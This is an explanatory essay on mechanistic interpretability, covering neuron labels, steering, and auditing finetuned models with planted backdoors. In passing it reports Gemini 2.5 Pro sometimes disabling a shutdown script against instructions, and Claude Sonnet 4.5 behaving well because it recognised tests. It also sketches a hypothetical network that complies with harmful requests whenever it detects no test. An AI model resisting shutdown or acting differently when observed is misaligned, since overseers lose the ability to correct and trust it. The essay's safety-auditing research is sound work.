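The third objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several paths that the researchers could interpret.

A fact can be spread across several neurons and still be readable. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and gives "Paris" a score 4 points higher than "Rome". Eight neurons each supply half a point of this lead, some by adding "Paris" and others by adding "France" or "French". Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 3.5, so the answer stays the same. Only removing all eight eliminates the lead. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them held the fact, although each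 made a contribution that is easy to describe.

This weakens the argument that neurons are unreadable because many are involved, but it doesn't make facts easy to edit. The neurons that add "France" probably help with thousands of other facts, so removing them would damage those too.

"Related to the fact" is also a loose standard. The Eiffel Tower is related to Paris, France, iron, tourism, architecture and the nineteenth century, so many neurons would pass by chance. Showing judges neurons from other facts as well would measure how often this happens. A stricter test would use the readouts to predict the wrong answer that an ablation produces. If removing the "France" neurons makes the model name another European capital, and removing the "tower" neurons makes it name a different French city, the labels capture more than the question's subject.

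### Neurons as detectors

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap ask whether neurons are useful for safety work. Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, a model's own neurons need no further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chooses the neurons using the passages that activate each one most, its automated description and its J-lens readout.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, a modest but useful result. A keyword search for "kill" will flag instructions for ending a frozen computer program, while a neuron can respond to the context as well as the word.

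Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons. This is expected because a classifier can combine evidence from a whole layer. A classifier that takes neuron activations as input could copy a single neuron by giving it a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, so with enough representative examples it should do at least as well as any single neuron.

Neurons are therefore most promising where good examples are scarce, as with a new kind of misuse. A developer could pick a neuron from its description on the first day and train a classifier later.

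What a neuron adds to the output is a less direct guide to how useful it is as a detector. A neuron that adds "danger" might fire on threats, safety manuals and news reports about accidents. Its effect would be clear, but as a threat detector it would flag a lot of harmless text. It therefore makes sense that Shone and Dunlap use both activating passages and readouts.

### Neurons as steering vectors

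A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. They usually derive it from examples. A neuron's output vector is already in the right form, and Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". In ordinary use, the model adds the vector only when the context opens the neuron's gate. To steer with it, a researcher adds

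strength × output vector

to the stream in any context, with a negative strength for a neuron like the "John" one. Vectors chosen this way steered models about as well as trained methods did.

This result is stronger than the detection result because the neurons roughly matched purpose-built tools. It also supports the readouts, because a vector chosen for its apparent meaning had the expected effect on behaviour.

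Steering is weaker evidence about the typical neuron. A researcher can add or subtract each neuron's output vector, which gives more than 900,000 choices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A search through that many candidates could find a good steering vector for most common behaviours even if most neurons were unreadable. Steering also bypasses the neuron's gate, so it shows what happens when a researcher adds the vector, but not whether the model uses that neuron to produce the behaviour on its own.

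### Behaviours planted by finetuning

Finetuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. It can also introduce faults. To practise finding them, researchers build "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately trained to have a known problem. Shone and Dunlap used three kinds:

- A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt.
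- In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.
- In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs, which might be lists of numbers, seem to have nothing to do with it.

They compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. This is possible because finetuning starts from the original weights. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during the first round of training. If a neuron's output vector hardly changes, its new contribution on a given input differs from the old one by

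(new activation − old activation) × output vector

and the label from the original model still applies. An auditor can then look for familiar neurons that have begun to fire in new circumstances, without having to interpret the finetuned model from scratch.

The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that work from the weights. Working from weights is especially valuable for backdoors, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the bad behaviour in ordinary testing. (They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.)

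Neurons are not the only way to find planted behaviours. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the original model's weights from the finetuned model's and breaks the difference into simple parts:

new weights − old weights = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Like a neuron, each part responds to inputs along one direction, v, and writes along another, u, with a strength of σ. The strongest parts corresponded to newly acquired behaviours. Monitoring activations along their directions stopped up to 100 per cent of attacks on backdoored models, with false alarms in fewer than 1.2 per cent of cases. A neuron may already have a label, but the directions of these parts are new for every pair of models, so an auditor has to interpret them each time.

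Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that narrow finetuning leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can detect even from the first few tokens of random text. If the training leaves these traces, success on model organisms is weak evidence that a method can find faults that arise gradually during broad training on many kinds of data. A harder test would mix the harmful examples into a large and varied finetuning set, and compare neurons with these simpler tools on the same models.

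### When firing and output disagree

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists five standards that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or resists division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these standards and fail another. The "John" neuron plausibly plays one causal role, but the subjects that activate it do not form a coherent set.

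The opposite can also happen. The second and third neurons in this table are invented:

| What fires the neuron | What it adds | Judged by firing | Judged by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about John the Ripper or the fourth Gospel | "John" | Mixed | Clear |
| The first word of any sentence | A position marker for attention heads | Clear | No readable words |
| Text about Korea | "Seoul" and "footnote" | Clear | Mixed |

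Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's firings into modes by tracing both what drives the neuron and which later components use its output, so their method falls between the two approaches. By that method, the "John" neuron could have two modes if different neurons drive it in the two settings, even though it writes the same vector in both.

A safety auditor who knows only when a neuron fires, or only what it adds to the output, can misjudge it. For example, a neuron that fires on questions about investments looks harmless until the auditor learns that its output makes the model more likely to conceal a risk. The auditor might also be alarmed by a neuron that promotes concealment, without knowing that it fires only when the model is writing spy novels.

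## Whether readable neurons add up to an understood model

An auditor who knew what makes every neuron fire and what every neuron writes might still not understand the model. Going from "most neurons are legible" to "the network is less of a black box" requires further assumptions. People must also be able to describe how neurons combine, and the description has to include attention heads and the connections between neurons. It also has to cover worrying behaviour such as deception, which may be rare, take many steps or appear only outside tests. Potts raised the problem of combinations in his reply to Cammarata, and other critics have raised the other problems.

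### The same neurons with different wiring

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, each have a neuron H that outputs 1 when a request is harmful and a neuron T that outputs 1 when the text looks like a safety test. A later neuron makes the model refuse. Its activation is H in network A and ReLU(H + T − 1) in network B.

| Request | H | T | Refusal in A | Refusal in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, looks like a test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
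| Harmful, looks like real use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, looks like a test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The correct labels for H and T are the same in both networks. If researchers label the refusal neuron using only test prompts, they will also give it the same label in both, "fires on harmful requests". But network B complies with harmful requests whenever it does not detect a test. A researcher could discover this from the connection between T and the refusal neuron. In a real model that is much harder, because thousands of earlier neurons and attention heads write to the stream that each neuron reads.

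A system made of simple parts can still be hard to understand. In Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid turns on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours, but there is no general shortcut for working out the pattern a million steps later. Trained networks may be easier to summarise, because regularities in the world they learn from could produce larger structures inside them.

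Cammarata gives some support for this hope when he describes his improved version of InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. However, that network classifies an image in a single pass, has no attention heads, and doesn't generate text that it then reads back. His feeling that he understands the network is also weaker evidence than correctly predicting its behavior would be.

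Researchers do not agree on what the larger structures are. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began by treating circuits as known units whose boundaries only needed a formal definition, but came to see those boundaries as the source of confusion. The paper concludes that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of.

Neuron labels also don't explain attention. The induction circuit that completes "Zadie" with "Okafor" consists of two attention heads and no MLP neurons, so a perfect label for every neuron would leave it out. Even to explain a choice between two verbs, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many connections as neurons.

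### Three thousand small contributions

A behaviour can remain unexplained even when every neuron involved is readable, as a made-up case shows. A customer asks an assistant about an investment fund, and the model must choose between "safe" and "risky" as its next word. Three thousand neurons affect the choice, and each has an accurate label, such as "retirement savings", "market crashes" or "anxious questions". Of these, 1,600 raise the score of "safe" by 0.01 each, and 1,400 raise the score of "risky" by the same amount. The totals are 16 and 14, so "safe" wins by 2 points.

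The list of neurons accounts for the score that led the model to call the fund safe, but it gives no reason that a person could use. No single neuron was decisive, and "safe" would still be 1 point ahead if any 100 of the neurons that favour it were removed.

Small errors in the descriptions could also make a prediction wrong. Random errors mostly cancel out. With a typical error of 0.005 per neuron, the total would be off by only about 0.27 (0.005 × √3,000). But if the descriptions overstate every contribution to "risky" by 15 per cent, the predicted totals are 16 and 16.1, and "risky" wrongly appears to win. The judge models that simulate neurons could easily share such a bias, and tests on one neuron at a time would not show its combined effect.

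A better explanation would group the neurons. Suppose the neurons that respond to facts about the fund push the model towards "risky" by 3 points overall, while those that respond to the customer's anxiety push it towards "safe" by 5. The 3,000 contributions then reduce to two numbers, and the result looks alarming because the model had evidence of risk but the customer's anxiety outweighed it. Arora and colleagues found groups like these for questions about state capitals, where they knew to look for a state and a city. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar fault would have to find the groups without such a guide and, judging by inneratom-ai's counts, could have far more than 3,000 neurons to sort.

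### What "less than 0.01 per cent" could measure

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that he also thought Cammarata's essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's estimate that 90 per cent of poles have one main job could both be right, because the two percentages have different denominators.

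Hilton's figure could refer to how much of a model's performance an explanation reproduces. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate, the sceptic appeals to this standard and objects that current work fails to explain much of what makes models perform well. To measure it, researchers can replace part of a model with an approximation based on the explanation, then see how much worse the predictions become. They often report the result as

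loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the approximation) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

This number can make an approximation look better than it is. Suppose the original loss is 2, removing the part raises it to 10, and the approximation brings it back to 2.8. The loss recovered is 7.2 / 8, or 90 per cent. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, prefers to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the approximation. If every tenfold cut in training compute raises the loss by 0.2 (an invented rule), the rise from 2 to 2.8 corresponds to four such cuts. The model with the approximation then performs only as well as one trained with 0.01 per cent of the original compute, even though the loss recovered is 90 per cent.

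Real approximations have done badly on the second scale. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model usually reduced it to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the "loss recovered" measure gives misleadingly big numbers. Nanda added that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute. Under the invented rule above, if the loss started at 2, even the 2.9 per cent rise in Tigges and colleagues' sparsity test would be equivalent to losing about half the training compute.

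ARC's own research suggests another standard. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), a post that Hilton co-wrote, sets the goal of learning more about a network's outputs than one could by running it on random inputs. This matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model fails catastrophically only when two independent conditions occur together, each present in one input in 10,000. On average, they coincide once in 100 million inputs. A million random tests would show each condition about 100 times but have only a 1 per cent chance of showing the failure. In a billion uses, the model would fail about ten times.

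Someone who understood how the network combines the two conditions could estimate the danger without seeing a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to do this for powerful models. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the network, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Labels for the two neurons would not be enough, because the estimate also depends on whether their conditions tend to occur together and what later layers do when they occur.

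ARC is still far from this goal. Neyman and colleagues report progress on MLPs with random weights and on trained MLPs with two layers. Nobody can check Hilton's figure of 0.01 per cent without first choosing a standard for understanding, and its precision suggests a measurement that the field does not yet know how to make. But whether the standard is reproducing a model's performance or predicting its rare failures, researchers could read a large share of the model's neurons and still understand very little of the model.

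### Predicting thoughts in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, asks interpretability researchers to predict a model's thoughts in advance. This is a stricter test than explaining them afterward, because researchers who have already seen what a model did can usually find neurons whose labels fit an explanation of it.

Researchers could try this on the questions about capitals. Before running the model on a question about the state containing Oakland, they would predict that neurons for California will fire first and help produce "Sacramento". A correct prediction would be only a small success, because anyone could guess these steps from the question, which is the problem testingthewaters raised. It would be more impressive to correctly predict that the model will classify its user as a tester when nothing in the prompt suggests it.

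Yudkowsky's demand may be too strict as a definition of understanding. A programmer who writes a chess program knows exactly how it works but can't predict most of its moves without running it. The programmer can predict more general things, such as that the program never considers an illegal move. General guarantees like this would be more useful for safety than a forecast of each thought, but a list of neuron descriptions doesn't provide them either.

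A researcher at Transluce has raised a more practical objection, that neuron descriptions and circuits did not explain complex behaviours. This matters because Transluce produced both the descriptions by Choi and colleagues and the circuits by Arora and colleagues. If the people with the best tools still struggled to explain complex behaviour, more descriptions of the same kind may not be enough. But the failure could be partly due to the descriptions themselves, which predicted activations only roughly.

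Deception is especially difficult to rule out because failing to find it proves little. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little." An auditor who finds neurons that detect tests and sees them change the model's answers has strong evidence of a problem. If the search finds no such neurons, the model may be honest, or the mechanism may lie among the poles nobody understands, in the attention heads or in a combination of neurons with harmless-looking labels. More legible neurons would reduce the number of places where a mechanism could go unnoticed, but a failed search could be good evidence of safety only if the account of the model were fairly complete.

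### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said Cammarata's work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. He had already moved his team away from trying to understand whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers using this approach choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on today's models that stands in for it (a "proxy task"), and try the simplest methods first.

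One reason was disappointment with progress, including their own. They felt they had learned little from six months of making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because nobody knew what a given amount of remaining error meant. Another reason was that newer models show behaviour worth investigating, such as signs of scheming or an awareness of being tested, and most existing techniques struggle with large models that use tools and reason at length.

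When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. A very incomplete understanding of the model was therefore enough to partly repair a safety test.

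The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while working through maths problems that it would shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown came first, it always complied. This is a good argument for trying simple methods first, but this one works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, which is least certain when a model is trying to deceive.

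The announcement also listed obstacles to full reverse-engineering, which help to explain why clean neurons might not change Nanda's mind:

- Sparse autoencoders leave an approximation error that shows no sign of disappearing. Studying a model's own neurons would avoid this.
- Superposition may spread a feature across several layers. Legible neurons count against arbitrary mixing within a layer, but a feature could still depend on neurons in different layers.
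- Models now produce long conversations and use tools. Each randomly chosen token becomes part of the next input, so explaining one token covers only a small part of the behaviour.
- Networks can repair themselves during an experiment. If a component contributes 3 points to an answer and later components make up 2 of them when it disappears, ablation suggests that it contributed only 1.

Legible neurons would remove the approximation error and weaken the case for superposition, but they would do little about long interactions or self-repair. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. In the announcement, however, Nanda and colleagues said they could not rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment,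 and they described it as one bet among several.

Other researchers worried about what the new approach would lose. One commenter on the announcement argued that demanding a practical payoff within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how people would use their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that interpretability methods take extra effort but compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so the research that survives is whatever does best on the chosen measure, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

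Researchers can do well on a proxy task without understanding the model. Nanda and colleagues recognise a version of this danger. They warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying could do perfectly on a test and miss strategic deception. But proxy tasks can also measure understanding. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and see whether others, who don't know the goal, can find it.

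By this standard, the work on neurons has already produced results, in Shone and Dunlap's audits of finetuned models. These audits give DeepMind's team a better reason to take neurons seriously than the percentage of poles with one main job does, but they are not yet a reason to return to complete reverse-engineering.

### Networks trained with few connections

OpenAI has pursued a more ambitious route, in which researchers train networks whose wiring is simple from the start. A gated neuron in a model with a stream of 4,096 numbers has 12,288 weights, 4,096 in each of its three lists, and nearly all of them are usually different from zero. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few places, so a researcher has far fewer connections to follow. (The sparsity that Tigges and colleagues measured is in the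 activations, so each neuron can still have thousands of connections.)

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, compared sparse and dense models with similar loss. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. On average, the remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

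They also checked that the sparse models needed these circuits. Removing only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the model, severely reduced performance on the task. The rest of the model could not compensate, which addresses one of the worries about self-repair, at least for these tasks.

Forcing most of a network's weights to zero tends to reduce its capability. Every such sparse network is also a possible dense network, so the constraint can't improve the best loss that a network of a given size can reach, and it usually makes it worse. Comparing models with similar loss hides this drawback, because the sparse model has to make up for its missing connections in other ways, such as being larger. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that networks designed to be interpretable would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

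In the same month, Gao (2025) defended the wider project in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that claims of its death are exaggerated, and that the field has found increasingly simple circuits that faithfully reproduce what a model does. He wants to understand mechanisms even when other methods give useful results sooner, partly because this makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. In 2024 he had thought it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work", according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

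These results show that a network can perform simple language tasks with mechanisms small enough for people to follow, so learning language doesn't have to produce tangled wiring. But they suggest that ordinary dense networks with the same loss do the same tasks with messier circuits. The factor of 16 may overstate the difference, since Arora and colleagues found that the size of a dense circuit depends heavily on which units researchers count.

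*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. The experiments covered a sparse model trained on computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. One difficulty is that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

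This is compatible with Cammarata's claim about neurons. A neuron's activation depends on the sum of thousands of small products, and that sum can track something simple, such as mentions of Colorado, even if no single weight has a meaning. But it means that a dense network can have readable neurons even when nobody can interpret its connections one at a time. Researchers would need a way to summarise the connections in groups, and would again face the problem of deciding where one circuit ends and another begins.

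Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of network with "bridges", linear maps that translate between their internal states. They start from an existing dense model and train a sparse one and the bridges alongside it. A text can then pass through some layers of the dense model, cross a bridge and continue through the sparse one, and they train every such mixed route to predict text well. If the translation is good, a researcher could study a behaviour in the sparse model and learn something about the dense one.

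However, good predictions along every route do not prove that the two models compute their answers the same way. A sparse layer could reach the same result as its dense counterpart by a simpler method, and the researcher would then have a clear explanation of the sparse model but not of the dense one. To rule this out, researchers could use the sparse circuit to predict how the dense model will behave after a change to its internal state, then make the change and compare. Studying the dense model's neurons directly requires no translation between models, but researchers then have to work with its connections as they are.

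## How AI research agents study a network

Working out how thousands of readable neurons combine would take far more experiments than people can run by hand. A research agent can run them automatically, using each result to decide what to test next.

An agent chooses its own tests, so it might run five on an easy neuron and fifty on a hard one. Simpler tools follow a set procedure. In the basic form of OpenAI's 2023 system, GPT-4 explained each neuron in a single attempt, and the pipeline built by Choi and colleagues takes the same steps for every neuron. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Tamar Rott Shaham similarly says that earlier methods "merely label or visualize data in a one-shot process". Some systems fall in between. Liu and colleagues call the parts of their system agents, but these mostly follow a set sequence, drafting an explanation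 from the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and then writing a separate one for each group of activations.

### One neuron, step by step

Suppose an agent has to explain a neuron in a language model. (All the details in this example are invented.) The agent collects the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and most come from recipes, with phrases such as "simmer for twenty minutes". A one-shot script would probably label the neuron "cooking instructions" and stop.

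The agent instead lists three explanations that fit the passages: the neuron responds to cooking, to numbers or to lengths of time. It then writes sentences on which these explanations disagree and records the neuron's highest activation in each:

| Sentence | Cooking? | Number? | Length of time? | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmer the sauce for twenty minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.1 |
| Stir the sauce until smooth | Yes | No | No | 0.3 |
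| The train leaves from platform twenty | No | Yes | No | 0.4 |
| The train leaves in twenty minutes | No | Yes | Yes | 7.6 |

All three explanations predict a strong response to the first sentence, so that sentence can't help distinguish between them. The second sentence counts against the cooking explanation, and the third counts against the numbers explanation.

The agent next looks for cases where the surviving explanation fails. "The film lasted twenty minutes" reaches only 0.9, but "The film starts in twenty minutes" reaches 7.2. The agent changes the description to "a length of time still to come" and tries it on sentences without a number. "We'll be there within the hour" reaches 6.8, while "We got there within the hour" reaches 0.7. Recipes dominated the original passages because they are full of instructions about time still to come, so reading more of the strongest passages would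 only have made the wrong explanation look better.

These tests show when the neuron fires, but not whether its output affects the model's predictions. To find out, the agent sets the neuron to zero after "The train leaves in twenty", and the probability of "minutes" falls from 60 to 45 per cent. After "The film lasted twenty", the same change lowers it only from 70 to 69 per cent. The agent's report gives the final description, the tests, the rejected explanations and what the agent did not examine, such as the neuron's negative pole.

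### Why networks suit automated experiments

Everything in this example happens on a computer, so the agent needs no laboratory and can see a result within seconds. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, says interpretability researchers have "perfect access" to a network's neurons, while neuroscientists spend much of their time trying to get any signal from a neuron at all.

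Interventions are also exact. An agent can set one neuron to zero without directly changing any other. It can then restore the network to precisely its earlier state and run the same sentence again, which a biologist can't do with an animal's brain.

Agents can also study many neurons in parallel, because describing one doesn't depend on having described another. Parallel work helps less with combinations of neurons. The 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B form about 98 billion pairs, which is too many to test, so agents need a way to choose which pairs to examine.

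### FIND and MAIA

It is hard to tell whether an agent has correctly explained a neuron in a real model, because nobody has a known correct explanation to compare it with. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *FIND* by writing more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour they already knew. Some did arithmetic or edited text, and others imitated neurons by scoring how closely a word was related to a hidden concept. An agent could choose inputs and see the outputs, but not the code.

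In one test, the function's hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 began with a few everyday words, and "car" scored 0.98 while "cat", "tree" and "house" scored close to zero. It then tried vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "boat" nearly zero. After one more round, with words such as "motorcycle" and "helicopter", it reported that the function responded to ground transportation vehicles. This was close but too broad, because it includes trains, and the low score for "train" should have led GPT-4 to a narrower description.

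The best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. Agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders, for example. Rott Shaham told Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, that agents probably also missed finer details because they sampled too little where a function was noisy or irregular. Llama-2, a weaker model, often made up a function's output without running it.

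Schwettmann and colleagues also gave GPT-4 ten ready-made inputs for each function, two of them relevant. They then checked its descriptions by having another model use them to pick the right example out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time:

| Type of function | Own experiments only | Ready-made inputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concepts | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Factual relations, such as country to capital | 78% | 74% | 92% |

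Schwettmann and colleagues emphasise how much the ready-made inputs helped the agent. For hidden concepts, GPT-4 scored just as well with those inputs alone as when it also ran experiments. Its experiments did help with factual relations, some of which had exceptions, such as a function that gave the capital of every country outside Asia. An agent therefore seems to need strong examples to start from, and its experiments are most useful when a simple pattern has exceptions.

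The next agent, MAIA, studied image models. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built it from a model that handles both text and images, and gave it tools to find the images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images and edit existing ones. Editing is especially useful because it can change one thing at a time. For instance, an agent could test Cammarata's reading of the cat-and-car neuron by keeping the car in a photograph and removing only its V shape.

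MAIA was expensive and not very reliable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports costs of about $65 and $116 to describe 100 neurons in two image models, even with MAIA running on a cheaper model than the original. These costs include second attempts, because MAIA produced no description on the first run for about 10 neurons in one image model and 20 in the other. Choi and colleagues' pipeline for language models cost less than 5 cents per neuron.

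### Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's two loops

Before an agent can explain a neuron, it needs to know which one to look at. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that both finds and explains features. One agent finds features that may be relevant to a request such as "find features for Spanish", another explains them, and a supervisor passes work between the two. Most of the experiments used sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

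For each candidate description, the explaining agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all through the model. It ranks the candidates on seven measures, including how well a language model can use the description to pick out text that activates the feature, and how much the activations differ between the two sets of prompts. It then revises the best candidates based on where they did badly. If two quite different descriptions do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

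The one-shot label for one feature was about knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting, with no mention of French. After revision, the agent described the feature as responding to informal French in discussions of technology.

To measure the benefit more generally, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the one-shot label with the descriptions from up to four rounds of revision, using the same language model for both:

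| Model writing the descriptions | One-shot label ranked first | A revised description ranked first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

They conclude that revision consistently beats the one-shot label, but I don't think these numbers show that. With four revised descriptions competing against one original, a revised one would come first 80 per cent of the time even if all five were equally good. Gemini's result is almost exactly what chance would give, and Claude's is only two features better (50 out of 60 instead of 48). GPT-4o mini did worse than chance. In its largest run, the one-shot label came first about twice as often as any single round of revision. A fairer test would compare the one-shot label with only the final description, on prompts that neither had influenced.

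The measures are also noisy. Two of the revised descriptions of the French feature mean almost the same thing, but the average activation was 2.24 standard deviations above the controls on prompts for one and 0.72 below on prompts for the other. This is probably because the agent writes new prompts for each description, and a dozen prompts are too few to give a stable result.

The finding agent starts from groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages. For each group, it tests statistically whether a feature is more active on those prompts than on others. Testing 10,000 features at the usual 5 per cent threshold would flag about 500 by chance, so the agent corrects for the number of tests and drops features whose activity differs only slightly. A language model then screens the rest. For Arabic and Hebrew, the tests produced 3,394 candidates, and the language model kept six. In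 an auditing test, the system also found a direction that influenced whether a model refused a hazardous request.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried the method on ordinary neurons, in one of the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues had trained on computer code. Gao and colleagues had analysed by hand how the model closes quotation marks and identified four important neurons in its first layer. The agent found two of them in under two minutes, compared with about a day for a researcher. But its prompts made this easier, because two of the 16 groups were code with single quotes and code with double quotes. It missed a neuron that fires on both, since that neuron doesn't distinguish between the groups. The method can find neurons that separate categories someone has already thought of, which makes it less useful for discovering an unfamiliar mechanism.

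With GPT-4o mini, the full process took 13 calls to the model and about three minutes per feature. It cost $0.006, or 34 times as much as a one-shot label. At that rate, studying all 884,736 poles of Qwen3-8B would cost about $5,400 and take one agent nearly five years, or a thousand agents less than two days. But GPT-4o mini's revisions did worst of all the models'. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that GPT-5.4 would cost about 12 cents per feature, which would bring the total to roughly $110,000, a small sum for a large AI company.

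### Mechanist

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to study whole behaviours. A person supplies a topic, and a coordinating program hands the work to four agents in turn. The first proposes a hypothesis, drawing on a database of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work and another of 43 million papers from other fields. The second designs and runs the experiments. The third checks that the reported numbers come from completed runs and that any supported conclusion still holds when the method, dataset or model changes. If the conclusion doesn't hold, the fourth agent sends the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision, with the help of an independent review by GPT-5.4. In the case studies, all four agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

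The experiment agent has a library of 32 methods in 11 families, including probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and ablation. Each comes with working code, instructions, a list of common failures and an explanation of what the method can establish. Ranking components by activation size, for example, takes little compute but shows only a correlation, so the agent can use it to choose which components to test by switching them off.

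Two of the four case studies concern belief. If a prompt tells a model that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model may wrongly give Los Angeles as the real location, or give the real location when asked what James thinks. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, Mechanist found attention heads that affected the two kinds of question differently:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on what is true | Accuracy on what James thinks |
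|---|---|---|
| One head in layer 4 | 71% afterwards | 86% → 34% |
| Three heads in later layers | 78% → 21% | 100% afterwards |

Switching off random heads had little effect. To improve the model, Mechanist then used a probe to identify the type of question and strengthened the matching heads. This raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in a model with 410 million parameters, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in a model with 2.8 billion. Hints in the prompt raised it by 3.1 points at most.

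Wang and colleagues call this a "mechanism theory of belief". A simpler explanation also fits the numbers. The head in layer 4 might help copy a place name from the prompt, while the later heads suppress this copying. Without the later heads, the model would answer "Los Angeles" to both questions. That answer is right about what James thinks but wrong about the facts, which matches the second row. Replacing James's belief with a misprinted ticket would help decide between the two explanations. If the same heads mattered just as much, they would not be specific to beliefs.

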